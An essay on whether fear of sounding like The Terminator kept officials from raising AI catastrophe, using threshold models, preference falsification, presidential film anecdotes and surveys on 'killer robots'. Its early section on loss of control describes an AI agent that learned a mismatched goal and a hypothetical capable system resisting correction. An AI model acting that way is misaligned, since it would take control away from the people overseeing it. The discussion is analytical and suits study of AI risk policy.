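# Did fear of sounding like science fiction keep officials from addressing AI catastrophe?

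## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

In *What Happened*, her memoir of the 2016 US presidential election, Hillary Clinton (2017) wrote that her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. Many people have claimed more broadly that ministers, legislators and civil servants avoided the subject of AI's worst dangers, especially before 2023, because it sounded like the film *The Terminator* and would have made them look foolish.

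The claim is that some officials worried about AI catastrophe, or would have come to worry about it, but fear of looking foolish kept them from voicing or examining that worry. "Official" here means anyone in government or a legislature, including ministers, elected members, their staff and civil servants. AI catastrophe means very large harm to humanity from advanced AI, up to and including extinction.

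The claim therefore requires officials who worried about AI catastrophe but held back for fear of sounding like science fiction. An official who thought the danger unreal, and would have thought so even if science fiction had never depicted it, is not an example. Neither is one who worried but kept quiet out of party discipline. The word "some" also leaves the size of the effect open. One official who admitted to this fear would make the claim true in its weakest form, but would not show how much of the general silence the fear explains.

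### The dangers in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) contrasts superintelligence with narrow systems such as chess programs, which have beaten human world champions since 1997. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how superintelligence might come about through what he called an intelligence explosion, in which a machine good enough at designing machines could improve itself again and again.

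Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a case would require a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it the access to do so.

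The tendency need not involve malice. In one experiment the review describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The worry is that a far more capable system could have a similar mismatch and be able to resist correction.

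An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Policy documents more often use the wider term global catastrophic risk, which also covers ruinous harm to a large part of humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts find extinction from AI plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. An official could therefore dismiss the danger for reasons that some experts share, and not because it sounds like science fiction.

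### Why *The Terminator* became the comparison

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), the United States hands its defences to a computer system called Skynet, which becomes superintelligent, starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with robots. The BBC's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* (2024) names two earlier murderous computers, HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the defence computer in D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, and points out that neither had a body. Cameron combined the computer that escapes control with a walking killer robot, which made an abstract danger easier to picture.

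That face matched what many people already thought AI was. In *'Scary Robots'*, a nationally representative UK survey, 25% of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The film earned more than 12 times its $6.4 million budget, and TechSpot's *The Terminator at 40* credits it with recasting an old fear of machine uprising in terms of Cold War anxiety about nuclear annihilation. Picture editors routinely put the film's chrome skull on articles about AI, so the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson that he refuses interviews until the interviewer agrees not to use it.

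Associating AI with hostile machines is partly a Western habit. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) presents a review that contrasts the hyper-aggressive machines of Western stories with those of Japanese fiction, which are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon. If fear of sounding like science fiction did keep officials from addressing AI catastrophe, it may have done so mainly in the West.

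People who take AI catastrophe seriously disagree about how unfair the comparison to science fiction is. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) says that malevolent film robots became synonymous with the serious hypothesis and that the confusion "has often derailed the debate". On the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug argues that Skynet, apart from the time travel, is what people worried about AI fear. The Terminator films partly support both views. According to the BBC article, Skynet in the 1984 film interprets its instructions too broadly and treats all people as a threat, which is fairly close to the careless programming that researchers fear, whereas in the 1991 sequel it attacks to save itself.

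### From 2014 to 2023

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Good had all raised the possibility of losing control of machines decades before the first film about Skynet. The modern run of public warnings began in the spring of 2014, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. While it was in cinemas, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek joined Russell in writing *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for The Independent. They began by saying that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but that doing so could be the worst mistake in history. This is an early distancing statement, a remark that separates a warning from films before or while giving it. It shows that four prominent scientists expected readers to reject the subject because it resembled fiction.

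In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller and the standard book on the subject. In October the entrepreneur Elon Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. That month many AI experts signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded. According to the accompanying paper, which Pueyo quotes, estimates of the chance of building systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks varied widely, but few researchers would confidently call that chance negligible.

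From early 2015, an official who wanted to raise the risk of AI catastrophe could cite a Nobel laureate, a leading textbook author and several of the best-known people in technology. The claim that officials held back for fear of ridicule, even with such support, mostly concerns the eight years that followed.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Six months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. Few of the prominent signatories held public office.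 Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, was an exception, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, also signed.

The organisers had a similar theory about why people stayed silent. They wrote in their preamble that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that one aim was to create common knowledge, so that people who were worried would know how many others were too. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. This is good evidence of what campaigners believed in 2023, but they were thinking of experts and public figures in general and could have been wrong about officials.

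The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) calls it the first of its kind. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of unintended problems of control, but does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence".

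### Three versions of the claim

People who say that fear of ridicule kept officials quiet may have any of three things in mind.

In self-censorship, an official is worried but doesn't say so because they expect to lose standing, votes, influence or decent press coverage. In dismissal by association, an official rejects the warning without examining it because it resembles fiction, and so never becomes worried. In gatekeeping, staff or advisers keep the subject away from the person they serve by leaving it out of briefings or cutting it from speeches. Clinton's remark about her staff fits mostly in this last category.

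Gatekeeping differs from the others in where it happens, and it can have either motive. An adviser might delete a paragraph on superintelligence from a minister's speech because she expects newspapers to mock the minister, or because she thinks the idea is nonsense from films, and the resulting speech would be the same.

Each version leads to different expectations about what a researcher should find.

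| | Self-censorship | Dismissal by association | Gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public views | They differ: the official admits a worry to friends or colleagues and omits it in public | They agree: the official is as dismissive in private | The official says more off the cuff than in prepared remarks, or has never heard the case |
| Drafts | The author softens his or her own wording before publication | The subject is missing from the first draft, or appears there as a joke | Someone else softens or removes the wording |
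| Ridicule | Officials have seen others suffer it, or expect it | Officials join in, and mean it | Staff expect it on the official's behalf |
| When the cost of speaking falls | The same people speak up soon, and can show that they worried earlier | Little changes until the official meets the argument afresh | The subject turns up in briefings and speeches, perhaps after a change of staff |

None of these signs is conclusive. A gap between private and public views normally suggests that the private view is sincere, but a minister who agrees with a worried scientist over dinner may only be polite. Softer wording in a final draft may reflect a reviewer's judgement that the evidence was thin. Ridicule is hard to look for, because if fear of it keeps most officials quiet, few will be ridiculed. Those who speak anyway are likely to have safe seats or already be seen as eccentric, so the cases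 we can observe are probably not typical, a bias known as a selection effect.

The last row of the table is a less clean test than it looks, because the technology changed in the same months that the extinction statement and the summit clearly made the subject more respectable. An official who first spoke about AI catastrophe in the summer of 2023 may have long been worried and finally felt free to say so, or may have become worried after trying ChatGPT that spring. A dated note or email from before 2023 would show which explanation is right.

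### What each kind of evidence can show

What is in dispute is mainly motive, and for motive the kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows.

1. Recorded research interviews. A researcher who puts the same questions to many officials, and promises anonymity, can ask whether they had a worry, whom they told and what stopped them from going further. The researcher can also question officials who never worried, whom the other kinds of evidence largely miss. The people who agree to talk may still be unusual, and a question that mentions *The Terminator* invites an answer about it.
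2. Memoirs and other signed first-hand accounts. A named person vouches for what happened, and others who were present can object. But a memoir covers one case, and its author writes later, when an early worry may look like foresight.
3. Second-hand anecdotes, typically from a campaigner or adviser who reports what an unnamed politician said in private. These are useful for knowing where to look. Nobody can count them or check them, and the teller often has a stake in the story.
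4. Official texts: reports, strategies, speeches, declarations. They have exact dates and do not depend on memory, so they are the best record of what officials said. They rarely give the reason for an omission, unless an earlier draft survives for comparison.
5. Press coverage. It can establish that a politician who raised the danger met with mockery, and so that the reputational cost was real. It cannot establish that some other politician noticed and decided to keep quiet.

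If the question were instead how newspapers treated the politicians who did speak, press coverage would come first.

Even in interviews, it is hard to tell whether people dismiss an idea because it reminds them of science fiction or because they find it implausible. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* describes interviews with academics, one of whom said that the words "artificial intelligence" call to mind the Terminator. Almost all the participants thought superintelligence better suited to fiction than to reality, and most regarded existing AI as narrow and far from superintelligent. They may have learned from films to think of superintelligence as fiction. They may equally have been unimpressed by the AI of the day and used the word "fiction" for something they had good reason to doubt. To separate these explanations, an interviewer would have to ask what participants had read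 on the subject and what would change their minds.

Without any of this further evidence, officials' silence cannot show whether fear of ridicule caused it. Suppose that 95 in 100 officials would say nothing in public about AI catastrophe if fear of ridicule were common, and that 95 in 100 would also say nothing if officials simply did not believe in the danger. If an observer then finds that 95 in 100 said nothing, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 95/95, or one, so the odds do not change. The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever the rival explanations predict about the same amount of silence. Officials who were busy, or who had never heard of the problem, would have been just as quiet.

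An official's silence starts to count as evidence when there is a record that the official was worried about AI catastrophe and passed up an obvious chance to say so. It is stronger evidence if the same official spoke freely about other remote dangers that no famous film had made easy to ridicule.

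## How could a resemblance to science fiction keep an official silent?

A junior minister in 2016 might have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, found it convincing, and had a chance to add a paragraph on loss of control to a speech on automation. Most of her audience would have seen *The Terminator* and few would have read Bostrom, so if she had talked about machines that resist correction, many would have pictured the film.

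People who hear a minister talk about machines taking over will wonder why she is doing it. She may know something about AI that they don't, or she may have poor judgement. Few of them can check what she knows, so they rely on their impression of the kind of person who talks this way. Suppose they think that one minister in 20 has poor judgement, and that those ministers are ten times as likely as the others to raise the subject. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this minister has poor judgement goes from 5% to about 34%. The numbers are invented, but she can lose standing this way even if nobody in the audience is stupid or malicious.

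She can foresee this, so she cuts the paragraph. If she kept it, she would probably be mocked within days, in headlines and by colleagues, and she would face that alone. The benefit would be at best a slightly smaller chance of a catastrophe that may be decades away, and everyone would share it whether or not she spoke. She would also get no credit if the catastrophe didn't happen.

That last calculation would discourage her from raising almost any remote danger, whether or not films had depicted it. The American judge Richard Posner, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Politics Of Unlikely Disasters* (2011), considered a politician who looks five years ahead and a catastrophe with an annual probability of 1%. The chance that it happens within those five years is 1 − 0.99⁵, or just under 5%, so about 95 times in 100 a politician who does nothing will see no catastrophe in that time. The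 astronomer Martin Rees complained that for politicians "the immediate trumps the long term", as The Harvard Crimson (2014) reported, and his example was climate change, which people already discussed widely. Science fiction matters only if it adds to this ordinary reluctance, which it could do by making the audience doubt the speaker.

### What the written accounts argue

Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004) is about why societies neglect disasters that could kill most or all of humanity. In a talk on the book, which Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005) summarises, he blamed part of the neglect on an "imagination cost". Such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously" until they see the results, as they just had with the Indian Ocean tsunami.

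Posner's evidence is mostly about attention and money. In the chapter *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, he complains that these risks receive less attention than the federal deficit or drug addiction. In Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, he says that NASA was spending only $4 million of its annual budget of more than $10 billion on mapping dangerous asteroids. This evidence shows that the risks were neglected, but not why. Posner offers several causes that have nothing to do with how strange the risks sound. Politicians serve short terms, officials have too many matters to attend to, and each country hopes that another will pay.

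Posner also blames false alarms. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, a review of the book, repeats his example of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who warned on television in 1991 that oil fires in the Gulf War could ruin harvests across much of the northern hemisphere. The fires burned without causing a famine. Summaries of the book differ on Posner's view of films. According to Stone, he thinks they sometimes inflate catastrophic risks, but according to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), he warns that they make people complacent. He may well have believed both, and only experiments could show which effect is larger.

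Edward Parson, a specialist in environmental policy, harshly criticized Posner's book for haste and loose reasoning. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) notes that people tend to ignore very small risks but overestimate them when the danger is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded. A machine takeover is arguably all three, so its strangeness might have drawn more attention to it. Parson also records that Posner quickly set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance. Posner was hardly afraid of ridicule, since he had written a whole book against the neglect of weird hazards, and Stone thinks he enjoyed criticism. An official in 2004 could also have set the risk aside because it seemed far off.

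Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, asked when the absurdity of a claim is good evidence that it is false. It usually is, because familiar rules, such as that dropped objects fall, usually hold. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* quotes his three exceptions. The first is when a person knows the underlying laws and should trust them over appearances, as with a helium balloon that rises. The second is when abstract evidence, such as a statistical study, contradicts a familiar rule. The third is when the familiar rules themselves change over the period in question, which Yudkowsky thought true of most forecasts fifty years ahead. He argued that over the past few centuries, people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by saying "Absurd!".

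He supported this with cases such as the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for telling investors that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. But we remember de Forest because he was right. Plenty of other absurd-sounding share offers of the time were presumably worthless, so a fair test would need a list of everything people called absurd in 1913, including the ideas that failed. An official with twenty briefings to read and no way to check most of them has some reason to use absurdity as a filter. Yudkowsky's argument is also about dismissal by association, and doesn't explain why a worried person would keep quiet.

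In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger, AI researchers then at Berkeley and Montreal, treat poor discussion of existential risk as a danger in its own right. People who cannot talk about such a risk, they argue, will struggle to assess it or act on it. They list four things that could impair the discussion: false alarms, party politics, secrecy about dangerous information, and "association with science fiction". If planning for powerful AI reminds people of entertaining stories, they write, people might take it less seriously than it deserves.

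The only support Critch and Krueger give for this claim is a sentence by Rees, from an editorial included in *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Rees wrote that "end of the world" films may make it hard to persuade the wider public that real catastrophes could happen. This is a conjecture about the public. In their preface, Critch and Krueger also call the science-fiction image "a deterrent for some academics", but they cite no survey or interview. Neither passage mentions officials. Their entry on party politics cites something closer to evidence, a 2013 paper by Brysse and colleagues, which argued that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. If that is right, fear for one's reputation can distort what people say about a real danger even when the danger doesn't resemble science fiction.

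### Hidden opinions

The economist Timur Kuran's concept of preference falsification offers one explanation for something these accounts leave unexplained, which is how a whole legislature could stay quiet if many of its members were worried. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition, choosing a public preference "that differs from one's private preference". Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the concept to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed. Kuran argues that Iranians who disliked the regime hid their dislike until the opposition looked strong.

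In his model, a person with private position x chooses the public position y that makes the following total as large as possible:

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is what the person gains or loses in reputation by being known for y. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when y equals x. The reward for taking a side grows with the number of people already on it. Kuran leaves out whatever the person would gain if their side won, because one person's stance hardly affects which side wins. That assumption fits a backbench legislator quite well but a prime minister badly.

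Surprise at a revolution is only indirect evidence for the theory, since observers would be just as surprised if opinion really had changed fast. The theory also needs some adjustment for AI. In Kuran's model a person gains nothing by standing apart from both sides, but an official who worries about superintelligence can talk about something else without saying anything false. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that doing so is a burden. Leaving a subject out is presumably less of a burden than cheering for a dictator. If so, silence about AI catastrophe is easier to keep up than false support for a regime, and officials feel less pressure to break it.

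### Thirty worried legislators

If speakers face less ridicule as more people speak, speaking becomes worthwhile for each worried official once enough others have spoken. Suppose that someone who speaks alone faces 30 units of ridicule, and that the press spreads it evenly over everyone who has spoken, so that after n others have spoken, the next speaker faces 30/(n + 1). An official willing to bear 6 units to stop hiding the worry will speak once four others have, while one willing to bear only 2 will wait for fourteen.

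In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter called this point a threshold, defined as the number or proportion of others who must act before a given person does. His example was a crowd of 100 that might riot, but the same reasoning applies to giving a speech.

Thirty legislators might all privately worry about AI catastrophe but have different thresholds for speaking, meaning the number of others who must speak first. The thresholds run from 0 to 29, with one legislator at each. The legislator with threshold 0 speaks, which is enough for the one with threshold 1 to speak, and those two are enough for the one with threshold 2. This continues until all thirty have spoken.

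If the second legislator is more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the legislator with threshold 0 still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. The average threshold rises only from 14.50 to 14.53.

| Thresholds of the thirty | Average | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … 29 | 14.50 | 30 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, … 29 | 14.53 | 1 |
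| 0, 1, … 18, 20, 20, 21, … 29 | 14.53 | 19 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, … 29, and one outsider whom they all count as a speaker | 14.53 | 30 |

In the third row, a different legislator is more cautious by the same amount, and 19 people speak. In the last row, one respected scientist fills the gap, and everyone speaks. Nobody's opinion of AI differs between the rows. A journalist would probably write in the first case that legislators had recognized the danger, and in the second that one eccentric had made a strange speech. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Thirty worried people can stay silent, and many people can start speaking without anyone having changed their mind. A legislator can only count the speakers she knows about, which also explains why a campaign group such as ControlAI would publish a list of politicians who support it.

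The example is more fragile than real life. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that Granovetter's article contained no empirical test, and that his people know their own thresholds exactly and will wait forever. In their simulations people sometimes act a little early or late, with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold and L the share of the group that has already acted, both in per cent, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, one of the values they used, a legislator who is waiting for two speakers out of thirty and has seen one still has about a 34% chance of speaking in any given round. Someone would soon say too much in an interview and the others would follow.

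So one missing person is a poor explanation for the near silence from 2015 to 2022. If fear of ridicule was the cause, many officials must have had high thresholds for speaking up, or not known how many colleagues agreed with them. The other possibility is that fewer than thirty legislators were worried.

### Staff, and whoever goes first

Granovetter's remarks on strikes suggest why an adviser might be more cautious than the politician she works for. Being one of a few strikers is risky, especially for people with insecure jobs, so he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. A political adviser can also be dismissed easily. If a paragraph about superintelligence turns out well, the politician gets the credit, but if it goes badly, the adviser who wrote it gets the blame. She will rarely have to answer for cutting a good paragraph, because nobody outside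 the office knows it existed.

This is reasoning by analogy, and parts of the analogy suggest that some officials have less reason to keep silent. The newspapers would mock the politician and probably never name the adviser. Permanent civil servants, who are hard to dismiss, are more like the teachers with tenure. This kind of caution should therefore be most common among political staff during campaigns, such as Clinton's advisers when they worried about her talk of robots.

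The first official to speak takes the greatest risk, just as the first rioter is the most likely to be arrested. The press will write a story about the first minister to mention extinction, but by the tenth it will give the remark only a line in a story about something else. Listeners also have less reason to doubt a later speaker's judgement. In the example of the minister's speech, they thought someone with poor judgement was ten times as likely to raise the subject as someone with sound judgement, which put the chance that she had poor judgement at 34%. If several sober colleagues had already raised it, listeners might think such a person only twice as likely to do so, and the chance would fall to about 10%.

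The effect of earlier speakers depends on who they are. In Granovetter's simple version, every speaker counts the same, whereas Kuran weights people by their influence. The people most willing to speak first may include known cranks. If a crank goes first, other legislators may become less willing to follow, because the audience has another reason to associate the subject with cranks. A former defence minister who spoke first would do more to reduce the risk to the others' reputations.

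### Why other outlandish remarks cost so little

Politicians often say outlandish things, and many of them keep their seats. If sounding strange were enough to hurt them politically, they would be more careful, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why AI catastrophe would be different.

Kuran's model suggests that warnings of AI catastrophe lacked an audience. The reputational reward for a position grows with the number of people who already hold it. A politician who repeats a popular conspiracy theory pleases its believers, who will defend her and may like her more when journalists laugh. Before 2023, a legislator who warned about superintelligence had few such supporters.

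Yudkowsky suspected that people are more alert to absurdity when someone wants something from them. We may smile at a man who says he saw a little blue man yesterday, but we become suspicious if he adds that the little blue man will bring us gold in return for our wallet. Unlike most odd remarks about history or aliens, a warning about AI catastrophe normally comes with a request for money, regulation or a treaty, which gives opponents a reason to attack it.

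Sounding strange also hurts a finance minister, who depends on seeming sober, more than it hurts a politician known for being provocative.

Having no audience, having to ask for money and having a sober reputation to protect would make many unfamiliar causes hard for an official to raise, including ones that no film has touched. Films make the warning easy to mock because everyone already knows the joke. But films have been made about other dangers too. Stone's review lists *Outbreak* (1995), about a lethal virus, and *Armageddon* (1998), about an asteroid, among the films that Posner thought had shaped attitudes to catastrophe. *Outbreak* did not stop the US government from taking biological attack seriously. According to Posner's chapter, federal spending on defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism rose from $368 million in 2002, plus a supplement of $203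 million, to more than $2 billion in 2003.

By then officials could point to the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. In 2016 they had no comparable event involving AI. A resemblance to fiction probably hurts a warning most when the speaker has no real case to cite. This is hard to test, because the lack of a real case is also a reasonable ground for doubting the danger.

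Which officials spoke up early may be a better clue. If ridicule was the main deterrent, most of them should have been people it could hardly hurt, such as members of unelected chambers, members about to retire and politicians with loyal followings. If most officials were quiet because they saw no danger, the early speakers should instead have been the ones who knew most about AI, no matter how insecure their seats were.

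## Do films about dangerous machines make officials less worried or more?

A film about a dangerous machine could make officials take a similar warning more seriously. A minister who has watched a machine start a war on screen can imagine it, and may ask her advisers whether it could happen. Journalists say two American presidents reacted in roughly this way. The argument that fear of ridicule kept officials quiet relies on the opposite assumption, that a famous film discredits any warning that resembles it.

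### Two presidents at Camp David

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer of NORAD, which watches for missile attacks on North America, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Four days later, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen, Reagan asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot while the defence experts sat "suppressing smirks", according to MEL Magazine. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

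Fifteen months of memos, studies and working groups followed. On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed a confidential directive on computer security, NSDD-145, according to the extract from the book *Dark Territory* at Barnes & Noble.

Nearly all of this comes from one journalist, Fred Kaplan, in his book *Dark Territory* and a New York Times article, *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). MEL Magazine, The War Zone and West Point's Modern War Institute all draw on him, so their agreement adds little. He gives a detailed account with dates, and makes a good case that the film prompted Reagan's question. It is less clear that the directive depended on the film. Kaplan (2016) identifies its main author as Donald Latham, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), whom Vessey had assigned to answer the president. Latham presumably already knew that computers were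 vulnerable. The directive also put his old agency in charge of securing the nation's computers, including private ones, which led Congress to pass a law overriding it. The film may only have drawn Reagan's attention to something that specialists already wanted.

Kaplan takes Reagan's question to be about whether someone could break into sensitive computers, not about loss of control, even though the NORAD computer in the film nearly launches the missiles itself. Vessey's staff could answer that question within a week because the computers existed. An official who asked in 2015 whether a superintelligence could escape human control would have received a range of opinions about a machine nobody had built.

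The evidence from Joe Biden's case is weaker. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Fortune (2023) reported that day that, according to Reed, if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Two days later, a second Fortune (2023) article reported that the film had helped "inspire" the order.

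Reed did not say that. The earlier Fortune (2023) report also describes months of preparation, during which Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, his cabinet discussed it at two more, and Biden questioned technology executives several times. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard cloned voices. A film he watched one weekend can't have added much to that.

Reed's anecdote is still informative, because a White House worried about sounding like science fiction would hardly have volunteered it. The columnist Taylor Millard promptly joked that this might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise". Jokes like that hurt a president's reputation, but only slightly.

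These two stories reached the public partly because they are good stories. If other officials watched the same films and did nothing, journalists had no reason to write about them. Presidents are also unusual because they can ask a question that makes people in the room smirk and still get an answer from a general.

### Do films make people too afraid?

Many writers on technology complain that films make the public and governments fear AI too much. Ed Finn argued in The New York Times that stories of rogue machines are "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because they influence decisions about how real systems should work. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with concerns about bias that could be addressed and "people who saw Terminator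 too many times". If these writers are right, we would expect officials who grew up with these films to have been too ready to regulate AI.

The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), argue that people build "synthetic experiences" out of fiction, which then affect how they understand the world and behave in politics. They reject the idea that audiences discard the fiction in a story and keep the facts. Drezner gives a reason to expect this of AI in particular. History has very few examples of a new technology that threatened to end the world, so experts and citizens alike turn to films for comparisons.

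The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested part of this on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and Greg McNeal of Forbes had accused the campaigners of scare tactics. If he was right, the phrase should frighten people more than a dry description. In 2013 Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov, half of whom read about "killer robots" and half about "autonomous weapons". She reported on the Duck of Minerva blog that the wording made almost no difference, and that the gap was within the margin of error. Overall, 55% opposed the weapons and 53% supported the campaign against them, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*.

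Young and Carpenter published a fuller analysis in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. The participants had also ticked off the films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, several of which were about killer robots. Half did this before giving their views on the weapons, which put the films in their minds, and half did it afterwards. Young and Carpenter summarised the results for Good Authority, a political science site.

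| Comparison | Who was in each group | Opposition to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Half read "killer robots", half "autonomous weapons" | No significant difference |
| Reminder of films | Half listed films first, half afterwards | No significant difference |
| Viewing habits | Participants who had seen many science-fiction films, and the rest | Higher among the heavy viewers |
| Reminder, heavy viewers only | Heavy viewers who listed films first, and those who did so afterwards | Higher among those who listed films first |

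The study's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. With 500 people in each group and opposition near 55%, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly six percentage points. The label could therefore have shifted opinion by three or four points without a clear sign in the results, but it cannot account for a majority against the weapons.

The result for heavy viewers is harder to interpret. People chose how much science fiction to watch, so heavy viewers may differ from others in many ways. The comparison within that group is better evidence, because the order of the questions did not depend on taste. But it uses a small part of the sample, and researchers who examine several subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance.

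In a University of Delaware survey of 1,900 American adults in March 2020, by contrast, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted to do more to develop AI, against 55% of those who did not watch it. Both results could be true, because a fan may like AI and still not want it to choose whom to kill. But the two results fit badly with the idea that films have taught their audience to fear AI in general. Carpenter pointed out in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) that armed robots on screen are often on the human side. She suspected that people bring up stories of robot uprisings because they are already uneasy about machines that kill.

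Reminding people of films they saw years ago is a mild treatment. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not detectably reduce trust in politics, though most people would have guessed that they would. Fiction can evidently affect political attitudes, but its effects are hard to predict.

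A reader of Carpenter's blog raised a worry closer to the one about officials, that the phrase "killer robots" might trivialise the issue by calling up the Terminator. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities, and that the label seemed to do neither. But the average would also have stayed the same if the label had frightened some people and amused about as many others. Her survey also measured opinions of the weapons, not of people who talk about killer robots. A minister who leaves superintelligence out of a speech mainly fears how people would judge her, and she could be right to fear that even if a film reference changed nobody's mind about the danger.

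### Campaigners who feared the comparison

Carpenter also studied the campaigners. Her book *'Lost' Causes* (2014) is about why established organisations take up some issues and reject others. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), an article in *Perspectives on Politics*, she interviewed leading advocates at length and observed the campaign's main events.

Scientists began to warn about autonomous weapons around 2007, and in 2009 a group of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The committee asked humanitarian disarmament organisations for help, but they refused. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter writes that the hype around the issue made the organisations worry that people would see it as "science fiction", or that critics would accuse them of whipping up fears from Hollywood. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots,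 led by Human Rights Watch, did not start until April 2013.

This is the best-documented case of people declining to raise a danger from intelligent machines because of how it would sound. It involves disarmament organisations rather than officials, and a weapon that armies were already moving towards. Both differences arguably strengthen the comparison with officials. Disarmament organisations exist to raise unwelcome subjects, so if they held back over a fairly near danger, an elected politician had more reason to hold back over a remote one. However, military robots improved between 2009 and 2013, so some of the organisations may have changed their minds because there was more reason for concern.

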